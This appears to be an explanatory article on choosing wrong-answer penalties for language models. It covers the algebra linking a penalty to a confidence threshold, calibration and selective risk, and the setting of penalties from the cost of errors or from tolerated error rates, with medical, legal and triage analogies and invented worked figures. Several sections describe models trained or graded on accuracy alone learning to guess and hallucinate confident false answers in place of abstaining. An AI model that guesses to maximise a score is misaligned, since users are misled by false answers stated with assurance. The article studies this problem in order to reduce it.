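# Setting wrong-answer penalties for language models from the cost of errors in a domain

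## What a wrong-answer penalty is and the confidence it demands

A wrong-answer penalty is the number of points that a language model loses for a wrong answer, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Researchers write it as λ (lambda) and use it both to train models and to grade them. They use it because language models often hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements that sound as assured as their true ones. Under a suitable penalty, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is high enough. The required chance depends on how serious a mistake would be, which varies greatly between uses.

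A model that is 80% sure of the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult should answer in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. The same confidence is probably too low in a clinic, where a nurse may act on the answer immediately. A wrong figure could injure the patient, while after "I don't know" the nurse would only have to check a reference book. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same contrast between an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, and an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

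### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

When a question has one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, abstaining second, and a wrong answer last, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the guidelines attach no numbers to this ranking. Without numbers, nobody can work out whether a model that is 80% confident in an answer should give it or abstain.

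In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the model's answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. It then gives a binary reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this method, which is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, the wrong-answer penalty is λ = 0, even if nobody thought of it as choosing a penalty.

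At λ = 0, a wrong answer scores zero, the same as abstaining, so guessing can't lower a model's score. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while answering "I don't know" can't earn anything. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that a model's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. If the list of plausible responses is finite and at least one is correct, some response must have a probability above zero of being correct, so its expected score is also above zero.

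Most of the tests developers use to compare models also work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found nine that give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, an "I don't know" could well score lower (3 or 4 points) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

The choice of λ can reverse which of two models looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the same researchers found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini wins. Take off one point for each error and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions against −56.2 for o4-mini. (Both would have done better at λ = 1 by abstaining throughout,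 which scores 0. The questions did not mention any penalty.)

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, observed the effect during training. They trained a small model on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, with a prompt that explicitly allowed it to answer "I don't know". At λ = 0, the model hardly ever gave that answer, and it still got about 15% of the puzzles wrong at the end of training.

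### From the penalty to a confidence threshold

The remedy is a ternary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Exam boards penalized wrong answers long before AI developers did. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams have used negative marking or an equivalent credit for blanks, as the American SAT once did.

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering then earns 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

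p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining is worth 0. Answering is the better choice when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which rearranges to (1 + λ)p > λ, and so to

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. At p = t, the two choices have the same expected score. Solving for λ gives the penalty that produces a desired threshold, λ = t/(1 − t). For the paracetamol question, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2λ, which falls to zero at λ = 4.

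| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Average value of an answer that is 80% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −3.0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −19.0 |

λ is also the number of correct answers needed to offset one error. At λ = 9, a model must get nine answers right for every one wrong just to match the score of a model that never answers. The thresholds in the table rise very unevenly. The first point of penalty raises the threshold from 0 to 50%, while the ninety points between λ = 9 and λ = 99 raise it from 90% to 99%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, as illustrations, not estimates. These penalties correspond to thresholds of 50% and just over 99%.

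(A misprint in this arithmetic is still in circulation. The preprint of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The right figure is 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes; a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.)

The derivation assumes a model that knows its own p and acts on it perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same algebra and warns that it guarantees nothing about a trained model, which may misjudge its chances or fail to learn the rule.

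### Three rewards, one free choice

Papers that use reward scales other than 1, 0 and −λ can look more different than they are. Adding the same constant to all three rewards changes the values of answering and abstaining by the same amount, and multiplying all three by the same positive number scales the difference between those values without changing its sign. Neither operation changes which option is better. If a correct answer earns more than an abstention, subtracting the abstention reward from all three rewards and then dividing by the new correct-answer reward converts any scale to 1, 0 and −λ, so the converted scales can differ only in the penalty λ.

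For any three rewards, the threshold is

t = (abstain − wrong)/(correct − wrong).

The confidence threshold is the gap between the scores for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the gap between the scores for a correct and a wrong answer. *I-CALM* (2026), for instance, offers models 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so the threshold is 1.4/2, or 0.7. On the standard scale, where a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, the penalty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, even though the original score for an error is −1.

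Penalizing errors and giving credit for abstaining can create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues, who write L for λ, state that taking L points off for an error is equivalent to taking nothing off and giving L/(1 + L) points for an abstention. With L = 3, the credit is 0.75, so a correct answer, an abstention and an error earn 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each reward gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the rewards under the penalty. They preferred the credit version in their experiments because it is easier to understand. If a blank earns 75% of the marks, a guess is worth making only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

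A negative reward for wrong answers penalizes guessing only if abstaining earns more. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstentions. The formula gives t = 0/2 = 0, the same as plain accuracy. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" to the same question both received −1, so training did not favor either. Abstention soon fell to almost nothing. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no access to search ended up 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong. Raising the abstention reward to 0, which makes λ = 1, changed the figures to 38.7% right and 16.3% wrong. Per hundred questions, that is about 41 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer correct ones.

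Equivalent scales make the same decision best, but they may not train a model equally well. A penalty of 99 can produce very large updates where an equivalent scale with smaller numbers would not, so He and colleagues shrink their rewards at high thresholds.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Models can get the same average score in different ways. One can average zero by abstaining on every question, and another because its penalties for wrong answers cancel its points for correct ones. Researchers therefore also report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

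Suppose a model faces ten questions. On five of them it is 80% confident, and four of its five answers would be right. On the other five it is 40% confident, and two would be right. If it follows the threshold exactly, the results are these:

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 6 |
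| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

If the model had answered everything, it would have scored 2 instead of 3 at λ = 1, and −30 at λ = 9. However, by abstaining it withholds two correct answers at λ = 1, and at λ = 9 it is useless because it answers nothing. Selective risk is undefined in the last row because it is a share of the answers given, and there are none. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out this case when they define the measures in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

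The threshold and the selective risk are easy to confuse. A threshold of t limits the chance of error on each answer to 1 − t. The selective risk is the error rate over all the answers given, and it is usually lower than 1 − t if the model judges its chances correctly. At λ = 1, the threshold allows any answer with a better than even chance of being right, but only 20% of the answers given were wrong because most had a chance well above even.

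A model judges its chances correctly, or is calibrated, when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The standard comparison, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is with a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The model in the example is calibrated, since four out of five is 80% and two out of five is 40%. Suppose it were instead overconfident, reporting 95% on the first five questions but still getting only four right. At λ = 9 it would answer all five, because 95% is above the threshold of 90%, and it would score 4 − 9 = −5. The loss would come entirely from its overconfidence, since the penalty and the model's knowledge are unchanged.

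Calibration isn't sufficient either. A model could report 60% confidence on all ten questions and be perfectly calibrated, because six of its ten answers would be right. But its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers, so at λ = 1 it would answer all ten questions and score 2, while the original model scored 3. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore measures separately whether correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A penalty can make a model selective only if the model's confidence tends to be higher when it is right.

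### Where the number comes from, and where it enters

This arithmetic doesn't determine the value of λ, and practitioners disagree about how to choose it. Some would calculate it from the consequences of errors and abstentions. Others would start from an error rate that users can tolerate, or ask the people affected how they weigh a mistake against a non-answer. Many machine-learning researchers treat it as a training setting, trying several values and keeping whichever works best. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* grants that a penalty reflecting real-world harm might be ideal but calls it impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For benchmarks, it proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

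Practitioners also disagree about when to apply the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues build it into training and produce a separate model for each value of λ. Kalai and colleagues put it in the prompt, in what they call an open rubric, so that one model might adjust to whatever stakes it is given. A third option is to apply it after the model answers, using a separate step that estimates the probability that the answer is correct and withholds the answer if the estimate is below t. Terven and colleagues compare such a filter with training the answering model itself. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that these comparisons need some care because a model trained to abstain has one coverage and one selective risk, while a filter can move to any coverage by shifting its threshold. The fair test sets the filter to the trained model's coverage and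 then compares their error rates. A filter would also let the quiz and the clinic share one model, with a different t for each, if its estimates are good enough to separate right answers from wrong ones in both.

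## The view that the penalty should be computed from consequences

On this view, anyone who can put a value on a correct answer, an abstention and an error can calculate the penalty λ. The method comes from decision analysis, the study of choices under uncertainty. An analyst assigns a value to each possible outcome of each option, weights the values by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average.

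Let C be the value of a correct answer, A the value of abstaining and W the value of a wrong answer. Converted to the standard scale, these values give the penalty

λ = (A − W)/(C − A).

The penalty λ is the user's loss from a wrong answer divided by the user's gain from a correct one, both measured relative to an abstention. If a wrong answer leaves the user $30 worse off than an abstention and a correct answer leaves the user $10 better off, λ is 3 and the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75.

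The argument for calculating λ this way is that any other value leaves users worse off. If λ is too low, the model gives answers that do more harm than good on average, and if it is too high, the model withholds answers that would have helped on average. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that if a benchmark's scores don't match the real usefulness of responses, an overconfident or underconfident model can outscore one that expresses its uncertainty properly.

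A developer who picks λ some other way still makes the judgment. A penalty of 10 implies that one error is bad enough to cancel ten correct answers, even if nobody intended that. Writing down C, A and W at least lets other people check them. For example, a pharmacist can dispute the assumed harm of an overdose without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

### Chow's reject rule and Elkan's cost matrix

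The calculation is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the rule in its simplest form. The loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct classification, and c for a rejection. If the system's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing has an average loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject whenever p is 1 − c or less. With c = 0.2, it should classify an input only when it is more than 80% sure.

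Chow's rejection cost c and the penalty λ can each be computed from the other, since λ = (1 − c)/c. A rejection cost of 0.2 gives a penalty of 4. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that most studies assume c is below 0.5, which means a penalty above 1.

Like the threshold formula, Chow's rule assumes that the system knows its exact chance of being right. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, call this impossible in practice. *Removable Defects* (2026), citing work by Cortes and colleagues, adds that if the system can learn only a restricted range of rules, a threshold on its own confidence may not be the best way to decide what to reject, and it may need a separate detector. Both caveats limit what a correct λ can achieve, though they don't change its value.

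*Removable Defects* also describes the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The same system has to reject more when the stakes rise, so a system whose threshold nobody can adjust is badly designed.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, extended the approach to any set of decisions with a cost matrix, a table of the cost of each decision under each possible state of the world. The best decision has the lowest expected cost, even if it doesn't match the most likely state. A bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost much more than an annoyed customer.

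Elkan warns that all the entries in such a table must start from the same baseline. His example is a public dataset of German loan applicants, which came with these costs:

| | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

The 1 stands for the profit the bank misses by refusing a good customer. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether the applicant is good or bad, so the two entries in the first row should be equal. Elkan checks the table against the bank's accounts. With one customer in each cell, the bank earns 1 and loses 5, for a net change of −4. With four customers who borrow and repay, it earns 4. The two cases differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

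The mistake doesn't affect the decision here. The bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above 5/6 under either way of counting, because the difference between granting and refusing is correct in the table. Adding abstention as an option makes it easier to go wrong, as the dosing example below will show. Elkan advises counting benefits instead of costs, and measuring them all from the situation before the decision.

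Elkan also argued that changing the mix of training examples, a common way to make classifiers cost-sensitive, had little effect on two standard methods, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommended training on the data as they were and then applying the costs to the classifier's probability estimates. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a filter that withholds answers when the model's confidence is below t. His argument doesn't rule out training on λ, because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where a penalty changes the reward directly. But it shows that someone can accept the whole calculation and still keep the result out of training.

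### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a threshold for treatment in 1975. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, a later paper on the same threshold, gives it in terms of two quantities. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

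p > 1/(1 + B/H).

*The threshold model revisited* defines B and H using the values of four possible outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not be treated. B is the difference in value that treatment makes for a sick patient, and H is the difference it makes for a healthy one. The ratio H/B corresponds to λ.

Serious stakes don't necessarily produce a high threshold here. Suppose a drug does nine times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one. The doctor should then treat at any probability above 10%, because leaving a sick patient untreated is so costly. The equivalent penalty is only 1/9. A language model whose user has an emergency and nobody else to ask could be in a similar position: an answer that is probably wrong may still be worth giving if saying nothing is nearly as bad as being wrong. (If saying nothing is just as bad, λ falls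 to zero and the model should always answer.)

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, a diagnostic test, and set two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first between them. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as on the treatment.

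"I don't know" can serve the same purpose as ordering a test, because the user then looks for the answer elsewhere. Its value depends on what the user will find and how quickly. A model can reasonably abstain more often in a hospital with a pharmacist on call than in one without.

### Conviction thresholds in law

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied decision theory to verdicts in 1968, in an article that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012) summarize. Let Di be the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty one. A jury that puts the probability of guilt at P should convict when P × Dg is greater than (1 − P) × Di, which gives

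P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di).

Convicting corresponds to answering and acquitting to abstaining, and λ = Di/Dg, the badness of a wrongful conviction divided by that of a wrongful acquittal. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which fits the usual standard in civil cases that a claim be more likely true than not. For criminal cases, many writers cite the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, λ is 10 and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

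Blackstone's remark sounds more like a statement about how many mistakes of each kind a court should make. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a 91% threshold does not guarantee any particular ratio of these mistakes, because the ratio also depends on how well juries tell the innocent from the guilty and on how many defendants are guilty.

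Suppose 900 defendants each have a 95% chance of being guilty and another 100 each have a 20% chance. A jury that perfectly applies the 91% threshold convicts the first group, including about 45 innocent people, and acquits the second, including about 20 guilty ones. It convicts more than two innocent people for every guilty person it frees. Likewise, a developer who sets λ = 10 shouldn't expect a model to withhold ten correct answers for each wrong one it gives. The penalty sets the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake, but how many of each occur depends on the questions and the model.

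Kaplan thought the required probability should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), however, the US Supreme Court held that the standard of proof must be fixed in advance, for cases in general, because the people involved need to know beforehand how the court will divide the risk of error. A penalty fixed before training resembles the Supreme Court's approach, while one that changes with each prompt is closer to Kaplan's.

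### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer nurses' questions about doses. All the figures in this example are invented. Without the model, a nurse would look up the dose in a reference book, so that is the baseline. A correct answer saves $10 of the nurse's time. An abstention sends the nurse to the book as before and is worth 0. A wrong dose does $5,000 of harm if it reaches a patient, but pharmacists catch 49 of every 50 errors first. The average error therefore costs $5,000/50, or $100, and

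λ = (0 + 100)/(10 − 0) = 10,

for a threshold of 0.91.

If the pharmacy is instead short of staff and one error in ten gets through, the average error costs $500, so λ rises to 50 and the threshold to 0.98. The model, the questions and the harm from an overdose have not changed.

Abstaining may have a cost too. In the example with the stronger review, if waiting for the model only to read "I don't know" delays treatment and costs $5, then A is −5 instead of 0, and λ = (−5 + 100)/(10 + 5) = 95/15, or about 6.3. The threshold falls to 0.86. If the delay cost $12, λ would be 88/22, or 4, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right would be exactly as good as abstaining.

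The delay has to be a loss on top of the usual time spent with the reference book. Setting A = −10 because abstaining forgoes the $10 that a correct answer would have saved, while keeping C = 10, repeats the German credit mistake by counting the same $10 twice. It gives λ = 90/20, or 4.5, with a threshold of 0.82. The model would then give answers it was only 85% sure of, and each would lose $6.50 on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100).

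The same calculation works for other uses. Suppose a correct legal citation saves a lawyer $50, and a fabricated one has a 5% chance of getting past the lawyer's checks and costing $10,000. A fabricated citation then costs $500 on average, so λ is again 10. In a trivia game where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, λ is 1.

| Deployment (invented figures) | Correct answer | Abstention | Average error | λ | t |
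|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing, 1 error in 50 reaches a patient | +$10 | $0 | −$100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a $5 delay for abstaining | +$10 | −$5 | −$100 | 6.3 | 0.86 |
| Dosing, 1 error in 10 reaches a patient | +$10 | $0 | −$500 | 50 | 0.98 |
| Dosing, no review | +$10 | $0 | −$5,000 | 500 | 0.998 |
| Legal citation, 5% chance of a $10,000 loss | +$50 | $0 | −$500 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Trivia, equal gains and losses | +$1 | $0 | −$1 | 1 | 0.5 |

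Dosing questions alone produce penalties from about 6 to 500, and one dosing case has the same penalty as the legal case. So medicine has no single λ. The penalty depends on the particular deployment, including its review process. Mohamadi and colleagues' illustrative λ = 100 for medical diagnosis would suit this hospital only if one error in five reached a patient.

This also means that λ can go out of date without anyone changing the model. Pharmacists who see very few errors may start to check less carefully, so a more accurate model could need a higher penalty. Review also costs money. If handling each caught error takes $20 of a pharmacist's time, the average error in the first row costs about $120 instead of $100, and λ is 12.

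The calculation uses an average error throughout, although a tenfold overdose and a slightly early dose are very different mistakes.

### Where real figures could come from

Researchers disagree about how hard these costs are to find. Guan and colleagues say that error costs depend on the application and are usually unknown. In their method, the user limits how many cases of each class the system may reject, instead of specifying costs. By contrast, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) say in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* that people can state the cost of a rejection more easily than a suitable rejection rate.

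An experiment by Guan and colleagues shows how a bad cost figure can worsen a method's results. In one of their datasets, on a shellfish called abalone, only 335 of 4,177 examples belong to the class that the researchers treated as worse to miss. They first ran a cost-based method that assumed both kinds of error were equally bad and could reject up to 30% of cases overall. It rejected 73% of the rare class and correctly identified only 26% of the rare cases it did not reject. Their own method rejected 28% and identified 83%. When they set the cost of missing a rare case at twice that of a false alarm, the cost-based method rejected 42% and identified 73%. Much of its poor performance came from the assumption of equal costs, and even a rough correction helped a great deal.

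In medicine, the calculation could start from a scale of harm. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention sorts medication errors into nine categories, from A, where circumstances could have led to an error, to I, where an error may have contributed to a death. Category B covers errors that never reached the patient. A hospital could compare its category B reports with those in C to I to estimate how often errors get through review. The estimate would depend on staff reporting the errors they catch as reliably as the ones they miss, which seems unlikely. The scale also only ranks harms, while calculating λ requires knowing how many times worse one harm is than another, such as permanent harm compared with temporary harm.

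Malpractice payments are already in dollars, and insurers in the United States must report those made on behalf of individual practitioners to a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank. But most patients injured by negligence never make a claim, so an average payment describes a small and unusual group of injuries. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one injury in 50 leads to a payment and the average payment is $300,000. Using $300,000 as the cost of every injury would greatly overstate what the hospital pays. The hospital's average cost across all 50 injuries is $6,000 each, which may be far less than the harm to the patients. Payments also partly reflect lost earnings, so the same injury can lead to a smaller payment when the patient is retired.

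Courts have also ordered lawyers to pay for fabricated citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms to pay $31,100. Later that year, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. With the same hypothetical $50 benefit and 5% chance that an error slips through, the lowest of these sums gives λ = 5 and a threshold of 0.83, and the highest gives λ = 31 and a threshold of 0.97.

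None of the three sums measures the full loss. Judges choose sanctions partly to deter other lawyers, and a fine doesn't include a damaged reputation or a client's weakened case. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, sanctions with no obvious dollar value. Sanctions also leave out the wrong citations that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate the 5%.

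That missing probability may matter more than the dollar amounts. In the dosing example, raising it from one error in 50 to one in 10 multiplied λ by five, which is about the ratio of the largest of these sanctions to the smallest. A hospital or law firm could estimate the probability by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch. National databases can't provide it because it depends on the reviewers.

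### Harms to third parties

The people who choose the penalty often don't bear the harm. Elkan measures benefits from the decision-maker's position. In his credit card example, the bank makes the decision, and the full amount of a fraud counts because the bank is liable for it. A hospital is liable for only some of the harm from a wrong dose. If it expects to pay $1,000 on average when an error does $5,000 of harm, the average error costs the hospital $20 after review, and λ is 2 instead of 10. This lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.67, and patients bear most of the extra risk. Fabricated citations raise the same problem, since opposing lawyers and judges spend time looking for cases that don't exist.

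Supporters of the calculation can reply that it can include anyone's losses. Kaplan's Di and Dg were not the jury's own losses, and in *In re Winship* (1970), Justice Harlan wrote that the standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two mistakes. A hospital can likewise include the patient's whole $5,000. This answers the complaint about the formula, but a deployer that chooses the figures still has a financial reason to leave out harm it won't pay for, so an outside body would have to set or check them.

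A total that counts every consequence can still be unfair. At λ = 10, ten $10 savings for nurses offset one error with an expected cost of $100 to a patient, even if that patient gains nothing from the savings. A hospital that rejects this trade could stay within decision analysis and give more weight to the patient's losses, which raises λ. Or it could go outside decision analysis and cap the risk to any one patient, whatever the savings.

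Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, made a broader objection of this kind about courts, arguing that mathematical methods would conflict with other important values in a trial even if they made verdicts more accurate. But he wrote that one would expect a lawmaker, not a jury, to use a model like Kaplan's, to set a standard for the whole system. Choosing λ for a deployment is much closer to the lawmaker's task than to the jury's. The objection is strongest when a model's answer directly decides what happens to someone, and weaker when a nurse or lawyer will check the answer.

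### Putting a price on health

The formula doesn't always require putting dollar values on injuries, which many people dislike doing. Elkan notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and because λ is a ratio, the units cancel. If correct answers and errors both affect patients' health, the hospital can measure both in health. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* describes one such unit, life expectancy adjusted for quality of life. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares a program's cost in money with its benefit in health, without converting one into the other.

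This doesn't work in the dosing example, where a correct answer saves staff time and an error injures a patient. Any choice of λ there implies an exchange rate between the two, even if it is made without a calculation. If a correct answer saves $10 and one error in 50 gets through, λ = 10 implies that the harm to each affected patient is worth 10 × $10 × 50, or $5,000. That seems high for a day of nausea. If every error that got through were fatal, it would imply that a life is worth $5,000, which no hospital would accept.

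Suppose the hospital values preventing a death at $5 million, another invented figure. If one in every 1,000 wrong doses that reach patients is fatal, and the rest do no harm, the average harm is $5,000 and λ = 10 is right after all. If all of them are fatal, λ is 10,000 and the model's confidence must be 99.99% before it answers. It would then answer almost no questions, and the hospital would do better to strengthen its review or leave those questions to a pharmacist.

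## The view that the penalty should follow from a tolerated error rate

On this view, a developer starts from a tolerated error rate, for example 5% wrong answers, and derives the penalty λ that keeps the model within it. A hospital may be willing to set such a limit even if it won't put a dollar value on an injury. An auditor can also check whether the model meets the limit by grading a sample of its answers, whereas counting errors could not show that λ should have been 20 instead of 10.

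A limit on the error rate can also be checked against the errors a model actually makes. He et al. trained models to reach a target accuracy stated in the prompt, with a penalty derived from that target. At a target of 90%, only about 81% of their 4-billion-parameter model's answers were right, averaged over eight benchmarks. A developer who had promised 90% accuracy would find the shortfall by counting errors and could then raise the penalty, whereas one who had only calculated the penalty from the target might never check.

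### Error limits in trauma care

Ambulance crews have to decide whether to take an injured person to a specialized trauma center or an ordinary hospital. Undertriage means sending a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital, which may not be able to treat them. Overtriage means sending someone with lesser injuries to a trauma center, which uses up scarce beds and staff. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) tells trauma systems to set acceptable rates for both. It accepts 25% to 35% overtriage and up to 5% undertriage, if "major trauma" means a score of 16 or more on a standard scale of injury severity. It gives these rates without estimating the harm from either mistake.

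Other publications state the targets slightly differently. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives them as at most 5% and 35%, while van Rein (2017) reports the College's overtriage limit as 50%. The College has also revised its manual since 2014. A 2022 edition is in use, and the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2026) takes effect in October 2027.

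The denominators also differ, and they matter more. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews assess 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are seriously injured. They send 80 of these to a trauma center, along with 120 patients who didn't need one. They missed 20 of the 100, so undertriage is 20%, four times the 5% limit. But the College's manual also contains a grid based on which patients got the highest-level trauma team. In that grid, the number of missed patients is divided by the number of all patients who didn't get that team. The same method here divides the 20 missed patients by the 800 not sent to a trauma center, which gives 2.5%, within the limit.

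The overtriage rate also depends on the denominator. The College divides the 120 unnecessary transports by the 200 patients sent to the trauma center, which gives 60%. Newgard and colleagues divide them by the 900 patients with lesser injuries, which gives 13%. The Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) offers another denominator for undertriage, the patients who met a hospital's own criteria for calling out its trauma team, which excludes patients whose injuries those criteria miss.

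### Three meanings of a 5% error rate

A 5% error rate for a language model is ambiguous. It could mean that 5% of the answers given are wrong, which is a limit on selective risk. It could mean that 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, with abstentions counted as harmless. Or it could mean that no single answer may have more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

To see how much these differ, suppose the model's confidence is calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it is 10% to 20% sure as often as it is 80% to 90% sure. Under any of the three limits, the model gives the most correct answers by answering only the questions where its confidence is at least some threshold t. It then answers a share 1 − t of the questions, and the average chance of error among those answers is (1 − t)/2.

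For 5% of the answers given, (1 − t)/2 = 0.05, so t = 0.90.

For 5% of all questions, (1 − t) × (1 − t)/2 = 0.05, so t = 0.68.

For 5% on every single answer, 1 − t = 0.05, so t = 0.95.

| What the 5% applies to | Threshold t | Penalty λ | Answered, per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.68 | 2.2 | 316 | 266 | 50 |
| Answers given | 0.90 | 9 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
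| Each single answer | 0.95 | 19 | 50 | 49 | 1 |

The largest penalty in the table is almost nine times the smallest. When the 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the model doesn't answer, 50 of the 316 answers are wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise a 5% error rate, even though nearly one in six of the answers a nurse received would be wrong.

Counting errors over all questions also makes a model look better if it rarely answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model's error rate is 160 times lower over all questions (0.05% against 8%), but only ten times lower among the questions each model answers (1% against 10%).

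One way to set the penalty is to use the target accuracy among the answers as the threshold t, as He and colleagues do. A target of 95% then gives λ = 19. For an ideal model, this threshold meets the target but is stricter than necessary, since selective risk is usually below 1 − t. In the example, it halves the number of answers, and users lose 46 correct answers per thousand questions to avoid about four wrong ones.

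### The Lagrange multiplier

The link between a limit and a penalty doesn't depend on an even spread of confidence. A Lagrange multiplier is a standard mathematical device for turning a limit on some quantity into a price for it. Suppose a developer wants the largest possible share of correct answers while wrong answers make up no more than a share ε of all questions. Instead of imposing the limit directly, the developer can maximize

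(share correct) − λ × (share wrong − ε)

and look for the value of λ at which the share of wrong answers comes out at ε. For any given λ, the part λε is a constant, so it has no effect on which questions the model should answer. What remains is the ternary reward, and the multiplier is the wrong-answer penalty.

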